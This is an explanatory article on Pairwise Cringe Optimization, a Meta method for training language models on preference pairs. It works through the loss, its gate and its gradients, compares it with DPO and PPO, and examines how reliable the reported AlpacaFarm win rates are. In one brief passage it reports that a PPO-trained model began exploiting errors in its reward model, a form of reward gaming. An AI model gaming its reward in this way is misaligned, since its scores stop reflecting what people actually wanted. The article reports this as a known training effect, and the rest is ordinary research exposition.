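# Pairwise Cringe Optimization: training language models on preference pairs with the Cringe loss

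## What is the Cringe loss, and why extend it to preference pairs?

Pairwise Cringe Optimization (PCO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response marked as better. Jing Xu, Andrew Lee, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and Jason Weston, all at Meta, introduced it in *Some things are more CRINGE than others* in December 2023 and revised the paper in April 2024. PCO takes most of its unusual features from the loss it builds on, the Cringe loss of 2022, which trains a model on single responses marked good or bad.

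### Tokens, logits and two kinds of feedback

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit has no effect. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

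After pre-training on a large body of text, a model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them by minimising the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, for each token. SFT includes no examples of what the model should avoid.

Feedback fills that gap, and it comes in two main forms. Binary feedback labels a single response good or bad, as a thumbs-up button does. A preference pair ranks two responses to the same prompt as winner and loser, without rating how good either one is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) places preference training after SFT in current post-training, and before reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

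Two methods dominated preference training when PCO appeared. The older one starts with a reward model, which gives a single response a numerical score $r$. Developers train it on preference pairs by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The score also includes a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

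Rafailov and colleagues devised Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They showed that the penalised objective has an exact solution, which lets one write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

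where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. So $h$ measures how far training has raised or lowered a response from its starting point. With winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drift from the reference model, and the loss falls as the model raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. Each pair's gradient has a weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. In experiments without this weight, the model's text could degenerate.

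### Learning from bad responses

DPO compares whole responses, whereas the Cringe loss comes from a line of work on losses that act on single tokens. That work began as an attempt to stop language models from repeating themselves. Reversing SFT by minimising $\log p$ for an unwanted token gives a loss that falls without limit as $p$ approaches zero. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed minimising $-\log(1-p)$ instead, which approaches zero as the token becomes improbable. In continuations of Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%. Also applying the loss to the model's own output reduced it to 5.8%.

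The gradient shows where the probability goes. Let $p$ be the probability of the bad token and $q_i$ that of any other token $i$. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{\text{bad}}} = p, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\, q_i .$$

Training moves logits against the gradient, so the bad token's logit falls and every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens: the bad one with probability 0.50, a sensible alternative with 0.30, a middling one with 0.15 and a poor one with 0.05. One step of size 1 on the logits lowers the bad token's probability to 0.32 and raises the sensible one's to 0.43. It also raises the poor one's from 0.050 to 0.056, although the data contain no evidence in its favor.

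In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected mainly that unlikelihood training promotes tokens unrelated to the correction. Xu and colleagues later described this as a risk of raising the probability of low-quality or rare tokens. The objection is sound but easy to overstate. In the example, the sensible token gains far more probability than the poor one, and when a single good alternative already holds most of the probability, rare tokens lose some.

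It has some experimental support all the same. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, and found that unlikelihood training on generated text produced strings of ungrammatical words unless the learning rate was very low. Their own loss, which contrasts each unwanted token directly with the correct one and has no gradient on the other logits, could be trained safely at a much higher rate. It reduced repeated four-token sequences to 0.8%, compared with 33.9% for token-level unlikelihood. But after highly repetitive texts were filtered out, human raters saw no significant difference in quality between the new loss and the stronger version of unlikelihood training.

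This contrastive loss requires the correct token at each position. For repetition, the training text supplies it. But when someone has only marked a response as bad, we don't know which tokens would have been correct.

### The binary Cringe loss

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, took the missing token from the model itself. (The name abbreviates "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration".) For each token of a bad response, the procedure runs as follows:

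1. Compute the logits for that position and set aside the bad token.
2. Keep the $k$ highest of the remaining logits. The authors used $k = 5$.
3. Apply the softmax to those $k$ logits and sample one token from the result. This is the alternative.
4. Compute the loss from the two logits alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\left(1 + \exp(s_{\text{bad}} - s_{\text{alternative}})\right).$$

Good responses get the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}$, with $\alpha$ setting the weight of the negative examples.

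Suppose the bad token has a logit of 3 and the sampled alternative has a logit of 2. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{1}) \approx 1.31$. Its gradient is 0.73 on the bad logit and −0.73 on the alternative, so a training step lowers the bad logit and raises the alternative's by equal amounts. The gradient shrinks as the alternative's logit rises above the bad token's. If the bad token's logit is −1 and the alternative's is 2, the loss and the size of the gradient on each logit are both about 0.05.

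No other logit receives any gradient. In the four-token example, if the sensible alternative is sampled, the same step of size 1 takes the bad token from 0.50 to 0.26 and the sensible one from 0.30 to 0.55. The poor token ends at 0.049, almost unchanged. Its probability can still rise or fall slightly because the softmax rescales all the probabilities, but the loss no longer raises its logit directly.

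Adolphs and colleagues also trained in rounds, an approach PCO adopts. After the first round, the model generated new responses to the training prompts, a classifier labelled them good or bad, and the researchers trained the model again on both the old and new examples.

### What the 2022 experiments found

The tests used dialogue models that are small and old by present standards. Training for the first two tasks started from BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter Meta chatbot trained on Reddit conversations.

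One task was to reply safely to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, scored by the share of replies a classifier judged safe. The other was to avoid contradicting earlier turns of a conversation, using DECODE, a dataset of human-labelled contradictions, and was also scored by a classifier. Word overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation (the F1 score) was used to detect models that had become safe but bland, and it did not fall on either test set.

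The third task, FITS, was closer to real use. It consists of about 22,000 conversations in which people talked with a web-searching chatbot and marked each of its replies as good or bad. The experiment used BlenderBot 2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and measured the word overlap between its replies and a human-approved answer. The comparison included unlikelihood training and Director, a model with a second output that steers generation away from undesired tokens.

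| Training | Safe replies | Safe replies, second judge | Replies without contradiction | FITS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 59.4% | 77.2% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| Cringe, two rounds | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The safety figure of 99.9% needs some care because the classifier that scored the test had also labelled the model's own responses for the second round, so the model had been trained towards that classifier's judgements. Perspective API, a separate toxicity detector, also gave the model 99.9%, but it gave Director 100%. The model's clear advantage over unlikelihood training therefore holds with either classifier, but its advantage over Director does not.

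Results on FITS were more mixed. One round of Cringe training beat unlikelihood training by an average of 0.3 points, a small gain compared with the 2.6 points by which unlikelihood training beat the baseline. A second round raised the test score on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0. On topics absent from the training data, it lowered the score from 18.4 to 17.8, while unlikelihood training scored 18.5. Adolphs and colleagues suspected overfitting but did not establish the cause.

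They also acknowledged that the loss assumes a model already good enough for its top predictions to be sensible, since the alternative token comes from those predictions. In the four-token example, one draw in ten would pick the poor token, and the loss would then raise its probability. The authors saw gains at both model sizes but did not study how the starting model's quality affects the result.

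Another weakness is that the label "bad" applies to a whole response, but the loss penalizes each of its tokens, including the harmless ones. This matters little if the response is entirely toxic, but it matters more if the response is mostly fine.

### From labels to pairs

That weakness is a pressing problem with preference pairs, the kind of data most developers have. Rafailov and colleagues note that comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one. By 2023, pairs had become the more common form of feedback for training assistants. They still are, although people now supply fewer of the judgments. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic, with a strong model rating other models' outputs as winners or losers.

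The losing response in a preference pair may still be good. One of two competent answers to a cooking question may lose only because it omits the oven temperature, while its other sentences are as good as the winner's. The winner may also be wrong, only less so than the loser. Adolphs and colleagues recognised this second problem in 2022 and left ranked responses out of their study.

The binary Cringe loss can still handle preference pairs if we label every winner good and every loser bad. But it then treats a response that lost narrowly the same as a toxic one, and it keeps training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues kept the token-by-token contrast and multiplied each pair's loss by a gate that shrinks the loss as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser.

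## How does Pairwise Cringe Optimization work?

### The margin and the gate

The gate depends on how well the model already ranks a pair, and Xu and colleagues measure this with the model's own probabilities. For a prompt $x$ with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, they define the margin as

$$M = \log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x).$$

A negative margin means that the model is more likely to write the loser than the winner. The gate turns the margin into a multiplier between 0 and 1, and the Pairwise Cringe loss is the product of the gate and the binary Cringe loss:

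$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y_w) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}(y_l).$$

When $M$ is far below $b$, the gate is close to 1 and the pair gets ordinary binary Cringe training, with the winner as the good response and the loser as the bad one. But the gate approaches 0 as $M$ rises far above $b$, so those pairs have almost no effect. Xu and colleagues wanted the model to use its capacity on pairs whose two responses are closer in probability.

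The bias $b$ is the margin at which the gate equals one half. With a low $b$, the gate closes at a small margin, so a pair's influence on training fades early. At $b = -10$, a value often used in the paper, the gate is already below one half when the two responses are equally likely under the model. The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradually the gate closes. The gate falls from 0.88 to 0.12 as the margin moves from $2\tau$ below $b$ to $2\tau$ above it.

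The authors also tried a hard-margin version, which replaces the sigmoid with a step function. The multiplier is 1 if $M \le b$ and 0 otherwise. Unlike the sigmoid, the step function is flat on either side of its jump, so it selects pairs but contributes no gradient of its own.

### Two parts of the gradient

Both factors of the loss depend on the model's parameters. By the product rule, and because the derivative of $\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$,

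$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = g\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}} \;-\; \frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}\,\nabla M .$$

The first part is the gradient of the binary Cringe loss, scaled down by the gate. It makes each token of the winner more likely and contrasts each token of the loser with a sampled alternative.

The second part acts on whole responses. Because it has a minus sign and training moves against the gradient, it widens the margin at each step, raising the winner's log-probability and lowering the loser's. This direction never reverses, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}$ is always positive. The strength of the effect depends on $g(1-g)$, which peaks at $M = b$ and shrinks on both sides.

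Xu and colleagues describe Pairwise Cringe Optimization as a combination of sequence-level methods such as DPO and token-level methods such as unlikelihood training. They suspect that the sigmoid gate led to better win rates than the step because it provides extra gradient.

### How the gate compares with DPO

DPO's loss depends on the same margin. If $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin under the frozen reference model, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(M - M_{\text{ref}}))$ and its gradient is

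$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(M_{\text{ref}} - M)\big)\,\nabla M .$$

The sigmoid here has the same form as the gate, with $M_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $b$ and $\beta$ in place of $1/\tau$. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default, which corresponds to $\tau = 10$, and $\beta = 0.5$ for summarization, which corresponds to $\tau = 2$.

PCO replaces $M_{\text{ref}}$ with a constant threshold that is the same for all pairs. DPO training normally starts from the reference model, so at first $M = M_{\text{ref}}$ for every pair and all pairs have the same weight. The loss then rewards improvement over the reference model. With PCO's fixed threshold, some pairs start with the gate nearly open and others with it nearly shut.

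The sigmoid also multiplies something different in each method. In DPO it multiplies $\nabla M$ directly, so the push on the margin grows as the ranking gets worse. In PCO the push on the margin fades again once a pair is badly misranked, and the token-level terms supply most of the gradient for such pairs.

PCO does not use a reference model $M_{\text{ref}}$, so it does not need a second model in memory. This probably saves only a modest amount of time and memory. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that a later loss, also without a reference model, used about 20% less running time and 10% less GPU memory than a standard DPO implementation. The paper also notes that DPO could use as little memory if developers ran the reference model separately, before training.

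PCO also has no KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting point. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Xu and colleagues left it out because their models performed well and did not degrade without it, though they say it could help in other settings. Meng and colleagues had a similar experience with their own loss, where a low learning rate and varied data kept drift small. But they warn that a model trained without the penalty could, in principle, reach a low loss and still produce degenerate text.

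### One pair, worked through

The numbers in this example follow from the formulas and are not results from the paper. The example uses the paper's first-round settings for human preferences, $b = -10$, $\tau = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Suppose the winner has a log-probability of −60, the loser has −50, and the Cringe term, summed over the loser's tokens, is 80.

The margin is −10, which equals $b$, so the gate is 0.5. The binary Cringe loss is $60 + 0.01 \times 80 = 60.8$, and the Pairwise Cringe loss is half of that, 30.4. The gradient then has these weights:

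- The likelihood term on the winner has weight $g = 0.5$.
- The Cringe term on the loser has weight $g\alpha = 0.005$.
- The push on the margin has weight $0.25 \times 60.8 / 10 \approx 1.5$.

Most of the push on the loser therefore comes through the gate. Even if the model gives one of the loser's tokens a probability of 0.99, the push on that token's logit is about 0.015 from the margin and at most 0.005 from the Cringe term.

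When the margin push lowers the probability of a token in the losing response, it raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, rather than raising a sampled alternative. Unlikelihood training and DPO do the same. With these settings, PCO therefore lowers the losing response in a way much closer to DPO than to the original Cringe loss.

The balance changes with the margin. In the table below, the loser's log-probability varies while the rest of the example stays fixed. The DPO values use $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference margin of −10, which makes DPO's sigmoid equal to the gate. The two losses have different scales, so their values can be compared only within a column.

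| Margin | Gate | PCO's weight on $\nabla M$ | DPO's weight on $\nabla M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.095 |
| −10 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.027 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.005 |

At a margin of 20, the gate has fallen to about 0.05, so the pair has little influence. The push also weakens when the margin is very negative. If the loser's log-probability stayed at −50 and the winner's was −150, the margin would be −100 and PCO's weight on the margin would be about 0.002. The Cringe term, with a weight of 0.01, would then usually affect the loser more strongly.

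Because the loss is multiplied by the gate, it can also fall without any improvement in the winner. Suppose training takes the winner's log-probability from −60 to −70 and the loser's from −50 to −120. The margin is now 50, the gate is about 0.0025, and the loss drops from 30.4 to about 0.2, although the model has become less likely to write the preferred response. No term in the loss directly lowers the winner's probability, but the two responses often share wording, so lowering the loser's probability can lower the winner's too. The same can happen with DPO. PCO's likelihood term counteracts this effect, but it also weakens as the gate closes.

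### Sums or averages?

The example sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response, as the paper's margin equation does. The code in the paper's appendix also divides each sum by the number of tokens, and the two versions behave very differently with the reported settings.

Suppose both responses in the example have 100 tokens. Their average log-probabilities are then −0.6 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser, so the margin is −0.1 and the gate is 0.27. Average margins are rarely far from zero, since a margin of 1 means that the winner's typical token is 2.7 times as probable as the loser's. As the margin rises from −1 to 1, the gate only falls from 0.29 to 0.25, so it would hardly distinguish one pair from another. The method would then be close to binary Cringe training at about a quarter of the strength. If the code averages the loss terms as well, the likelihood term on the winner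 has a weight of 0.27 and the push on the margin has a weight of only 0.012, so the model would mostly learn to imitate winners.

In the second round the authors lowered $\tau$ to 1. With averaged margins between −1 and 1, the gate would lie between 0.00012 and 0.00002. This would be a strange setting to choose on purpose, but it need not stop training. The AdamW optimizer they used rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a factor that all pairs share.

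The hard-margin model's results suggest that the experiments used the version with sums. This model had $b = -10$ in its first round. With averages, a pair would pass that threshold only if the loser's typical token were about 22,000 times as probable as the winner's. Almost no pair would qualify, so the model would have learned nothing, yet it clearly outperformed the SFT model.

The other clue is the size of the settings. DPO sums log-probabilities, and its default corresponds to $\tau = 10$, the value in PCO's first round. Meng and colleagues' loss averages log-probabilities, and its gradient has a weight of the same form as the gate. Their settings correspond to a $\tau$ of 0.4 to 0.5 and a $b$ of about 0.1 to 0.8, far from PCO's values.

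Neither clue is conclusive, and Xu and colleagues do not state which version produced their results. The printed code is only a sketch. It passes a single set of logits for both responses, but each response needs its own set because the logits at each position depend on the preceding tokens. Anyone reimplementing PCO has to choose between sums and averages and then tune $b$ and $\tau$ to suit that choice.

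If Pairwise Cringe Optimization did use summed log-probabilities, the gate is sensitive to length, because every extra token lowers a response's total. At −0.6 per token, a winner that is 17 tokens longer than an equally fluent loser already has a margin of about −10. The gate would therefore give more weight to pairs with a longer winner and little to those with a longer loser.

Meng and colleagues found that response length can seriously harm training when the loss has no reference model. When they summed log-probabilities in their own loss instead of averaging them, a 7-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its text became long and repetitive. PCO has a likelihood term on the winner, which their loss lacks, but such a term may not be enough to prevent this. They also tested Contrastive Preference Optimization, which includes such a term, sums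 log-probabilities and has no reference model. The same model trained with that method had a length-adjusted win rate of only 9.8%, and its responses were on average 50% longer than those from Meng and colleagues' own method.

### The two training rounds

The loss alone needs only preference pairs. The full procedure adds a reward model and a second round of training:

1. Train the SFT model with the Pairwise Cringe loss on the original preference pairs.
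2. Use the resulting model to sample four responses to each of a set of new prompts.
3. Score every response with the reward model. Keep the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and discard the other two.
4. Return to the SFT model and train it with the same loss on the original and new pairs together.

The first trained model is thus used only to generate responses, and the final model does not inherit its weights. This likely keeps drift in the first round from carrying over directly into the second. According to the paper, steps 2 to 4 could be repeated, but training stopped after two rounds.

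The main experiments used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that supplies instructions, preference data and a reward model. It has 10,000 instructions with human-labelled pairs and another 20,000 without responses. Each of those 20,000 could add one new pair, so about two thirds of the data in the second round came from the model's own output.

The loop resembles the one Adolphs and colleagues used in 2022, but with new prompts instead of the original ones and scored pairs instead of binary labels. PCO needs the reward model's scores only once, between the rounds, rather than throughout training as PPO does.

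### Why pair the best with the worst?

Four responses can form six pairs, and PCO uses only one of them. In an experiment on movie-review sentiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each prompt and trained on all six pairs. Xu and colleagues did not compare their rule for choosing a pair with any other.

Pairing the best and worst of four responses produces a clearer contrast than pairing two at random. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst are on average 2.1 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for a random pair. A wider gap makes it less likely that the reward model has ranked the two responses in the wrong order.

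In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of the best and worst responses to each prompt. Performance fluctuated or declined as they increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. They then drew 200 samples per prompt and compared 21 ways of choosing the pair. Using a loser about two standard deviations below the mean score generally worked better than using the worst response. For one model, pairing that loser with a winner two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairs with nearly equal scores did much worse, at 34.6%.

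The pairs with the most extreme scores also gave the lowest training loss, which led Xiao and colleagues to suspect overfitting. A very bad response is easy to tell apart from a good one, so the model may learn little from the comparison. They recommended taking the loser from only five samples and the winner from as many as is feasible. PCO uses four samples, which is close to their recommendation for the loser, but a larger pool might have supplied better winners. These tests used DPO, and nobody has shown that the same choice is best for the Pairwise Cringe loss.

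*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off when training a reward model on such pairs. Drawing more samples per prompt widens the margin between winner and loser but reduces connectivity, which is roughly how well the comparisons link different responses to one another. Both properties affect how much data a learner needs.

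### Reported settings

All the Cringe methods in the paper drew the alternative token from the top $k = 5$ candidates. The other settings varied by round and by the source of the preference labels, which are called "simulated" when they come from language models instead of people.

| Loss | Preferences | Round | $\alpha$ | $b$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | Human | 1 | 0.005 | – | – |
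| Binary Cringe | Human | 2 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Hard margin | Human | 1 | 0.005 | −10 | – |
| Hard margin | Human | 2 | 0.01 | 10 | – |
| Pairwise Cringe | Human | 1 | 0.01 | −10 | 10 |
| Pairwise Cringe | Human | 2 | 0.005 | −10 | 1 |
| Pairwise Cringe | Simulated | 1 | 0.005 | 0 | 10 |
| Pairwise Cringe | Simulated | 2 | 0.01 | −10 | 1 |

Training ran for at most 1,000 updates of up to 512 examples each, and typically took less than three hours on up to 16 A100 GPUs.

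The change in $\tau$ makes the second round much more selective. With summed log-probabilities, the gate falls from 0.99 at a margin of −15 to 0.01 at −5, so training concentrates on pairs for which the model strongly favors the loser. Xu and colleagues found that $\tau$ had to be the right magnitude, between 1 and 10 in their experiments. $b$ mattered less. In the first round on human preferences, changing it from −10 to 0 lowered the win rate from 52.0% to 50.9%.

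## Did it beat DPO and PPO?

Xu and colleagues tested Pairwise Cringe Optimization on reducing a small model's repetition, which a program can measure exactly, and on following general instructions. The reported wins over DPO and PPO come from the instruction-following task.

### The repetition experiment

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on web text to predict the next sentence, then had it continue each passage in two ways. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token and often repeats itself. Beam search with blocking tracks several candidate continuations and rules out any that would repeat a three-word sequence. Whenever the greedy continuation contained a repeat, the researchers labelled it the loser and the blocked continuation the winner. This produced 49,285 preference pairs without human labelling.

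After training, each model continued new passages with greedy decoding. Xu and colleagues counted the repeated three-word sequences in each response, including any copied from the passage. They used F1 against the human-written continuation as a rough check on quality.

| Text | Repeats per response | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.89 | – |
| SFT model | 15.21 | 0.1165 |
| Binary Cringe, one round | 1.18 | 0.1125 |
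| Pairwise Cringe, one round | 1.39 | 0.1236 |

One round of training with either binary Cringe or Pairwise Cringe removed more than 90% of the repetition. Binary Cringe removed slightly more, but its F1 fell below the SFT model's, while Pairwise Cringe's F1 rose above the SFT model's. A second round raised F1 for both, though binary Cringe still did not beat the SFT model. After that round, the Pairwise Cringe model repeated itself about as rarely as people do, as did the DPO model, and the binary Cringe model repeated itself slightly more.

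Pairwise Cringe also had a slightly higher F1 than DPO, but the authors describe the two methods as performing similarly on this task. The improvement over binary Cringe is clearer. The gate may explain this improvement, because it stops the loss from lowering the probability of harmless words in repetitive text once the model no longer favors that text. The experiment did not test that explanation directly.

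### Win rates on AlpacaFarm

The second task used *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing preference-training methods cheaply. Every method started from the same model, Meta's Llama 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. All could train on the benchmark's preference pairs, and those that generate their own responses could also use its 20,000 extra prompts.

The test consists of 805 instructions from five public collections. For each one, a language model acts as judge and compares the model's response with one from Davinci-003, an OpenAI model, so a win rate of 50% means the two are level. Dubois and colleagues built 13 judges by combining GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci-003 with different prompts. These judges agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, and another human rater did so 66% of the time.

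These are the win rates for training on human preferences:

| Method | Reward model and extra prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | No | 36.7% |
| Binary Cringe, one round | No | 45.9% |
| Hard margin, one round | No | 47.8% |
| DPO, one round | No | 50.2% |
| Pairwise Cringe, one round | No | 52.0% |
| PPO | Yes | 48.5% |
| Binary Cringe, two rounds | Yes | 47.7% |
| Hard margin, two rounds | Yes | 49.9% |
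| Iterative DPO, two rounds | Yes | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe, two rounds | Yes | 54.7% |

Xu and colleagues also trained on simulated preferences. Pairwise Cringe reached 50.6% after one round and 54.5% after two. Binary Cringe reached 45.6% after one round, and PPO and DPO each reached 46.8%. The PPO and DPO figures came from Dubois and colleagues, who trained each model once. The 3.8-point lead over DPO after one round may therefore partly reflect differences between the two teams' code and tuning.

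### One round against two

In the paper's main comparison, Pairwise Cringe scores 54.7% and DPO scores 50.2%. But the Pairwise Cringe model had two rounds of training, a reward model and 20,000 extra prompts, while the DPO model had one round on the original pairs. The gap is 1.8 points when both methods get one round and 1.1 points when both get two.

The second round of training made more difference than the choice between these two losses. It added 3.4 points to DPO and 2.7 to Pairwise Cringe. Xu and colleagues ran Iterative DPO themselves but reported the result in a separate table from the main comparison.

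The comparison with PPO is more even in this respect because PPO also uses the reward model and the extra prompts. Pairwise Cringe led PPO by 6.2 points after two rounds.

### Are the gaps larger than the noise?

Dubois and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.7 points for each win rate. The 805 prompts are a sample of everything users might ask, and a different 805 would give a slightly different result. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is roughly

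$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to 1.8 points when $p = 0.5$ and $n = 805$. If the errors of two models were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be $\sqrt{2} \times 1.7 \approx 2.4$ points. A gap would then have to exceed about 4.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

By that standard, the like-for-like leads over DPO could easily be chance, and even the 4.5-point lead in the main comparison falls just short. The lead over PPO is large enough, as are the leads over binary Cringe of 6.1 points after one round and 7.0 after two. The soft gate's leads over the hard one, 4.2 and 4.8 points, are borderline.

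Xu and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, which reduces only part of this error. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and two training runs can produce slightly different models. Averaging over runs reduces both effects. But every run faced the same 805 prompts, so if those prompts happen to favor one method, they favor it in all three runs. (PPO's figure is also a three-seed average, although there was only one PPO model. In that case the seeds can only have changed the sampling of responses or the judging.)

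Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the problem with a test of 100 true-or-false questions, on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. If each model gives the same answers every time, rerunning the test shows no variation. But the two-point difference could easily be due to chance in which questions were on the test.

A paired test could be sharper, because both models answered the same prompts. If they tend to do well on the same ones, much of the luck cancels out when we compare them prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference as

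$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. With a standard error of 1.7 for each model and $\rho = 0.5$, the result is 1.7 points instead of 2.4. This matches a rule of thumb that Wang found to hold on many benchmarks: the paired standard error is about as large as that of a single model's score.

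Averaging three runs could at best divide this by $\sqrt{3}$, to about 1.0, and only if none of the remaining noise came from the choice of prompts. The threshold for significance would then be about 1.9 points, still slightly above Pairwise Cringe's 1.8-point lead. This estimate is rough, because two models trained from the same starting point on the same preference pairs may succeed and fail on the same prompts more often than most, which would lower the threshold. Checking this would require the verdict on each prompt, but the paper gives only averages.

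Pairwise Cringe came out ahead of DPO in both rounds, which counts slightly in its favor. But the two comparisons used the same prompts and judges, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### How strong were the baselines?

Differences in tuning can also produce small gaps. Xu and colleagues list their settings for Pairwise Cringe but not for DPO. Changing $b$ alone moved Pairwise Cringe's first-round win rate by 1.1 points, as much as its final lead over Iterative DPO. A slightly better choice of $\beta$ or learning rate for DPO might have closed that gap. Still, their DPO model was not an obviously weak baseline, since it beat PPO without using a reward model.

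Xu and colleagues evaluated a PPO model that Dubois and colleagues had already trained on the same human preferences, rather than training their own. There are good reasons for this choice. PPO was the best training method in the original AlpacaFarm study, and Dubois and colleagues had no stake in the later comparison when they tuned it.

The PPO model was tuned to finish training with limited compute. It reached its best performance in under two hours on eight A100 GPUs, while the Cringe runs typically took up to three hours on as many as 16. PPO's win rate also rose and then fell as training continued, because the model began to exploit errors in the reward model, so the result depends on when training stops. The 6.2-point lead is good evidence that PCO beat this PPO model, but weaker evidence that it would beat PPO with more tuning.

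### Would people agree with the judges?

Xu and colleagues ran no human evaluation, but AlpacaFarm exists partly so that researchers can skip that step. Dubois and colleagues ranked methods once with simulated feedback and judges and once with human feedback and judges. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

However, the simulated win rates in that comparison ranged from 11% to 79%, and a high correlation over such a wide range is weak evidence that the simulated judges can rank models with similar win rates. They put a model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations 2.5 points ahead of the one fine-tuned on 10,000, while human raters put it 3.6 points behind. Pairwise Cringe's like-for-like leads over DPO are smaller than either difference. Checking those leads with human raters would not have cost much, since Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers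 $242 to evaluate one model on all 805 prompts.

The results from simulated preferences need more caution. PPO training on such preferences raised the win rate with simulated judges from 36.7% to 46.8%. But with human raters, a PPO model trained this way won 43% of the time, no better than the SFT model's 44%. Pairwise Cringe's 54.5% win rate may likewise overstate how much people would like its responses.

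### Length bias

AlpacaFarm's simulated judges preferred the longer of two responses 64% of the time, and human raters did so 62% of the time. Preference training tends to produce longer responses. The SFT model's responses averaged 278 characters, while those of PPO models trained on human preferences averaged 496 to 683, depending on how long training ran. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found on three datasets that reinforcement learning from human feedback relied to a surprising extent on making responses longer.

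Xu and colleagues do not report response lengths for any method, but there are two reasons to expect PCO to lengthen them. The first, which also applies to Iterative DPO, is that the second round uses the reward model to choose the best of four responses as the winner. When Dubois and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences to pick the best of four responses from the SFT model, the average length rose by more than 70%, to 479 characters. The second reason applies only to PCO. If its margin uses summed log-probabilities, the gate gives more weight to pairs with a longer winner.

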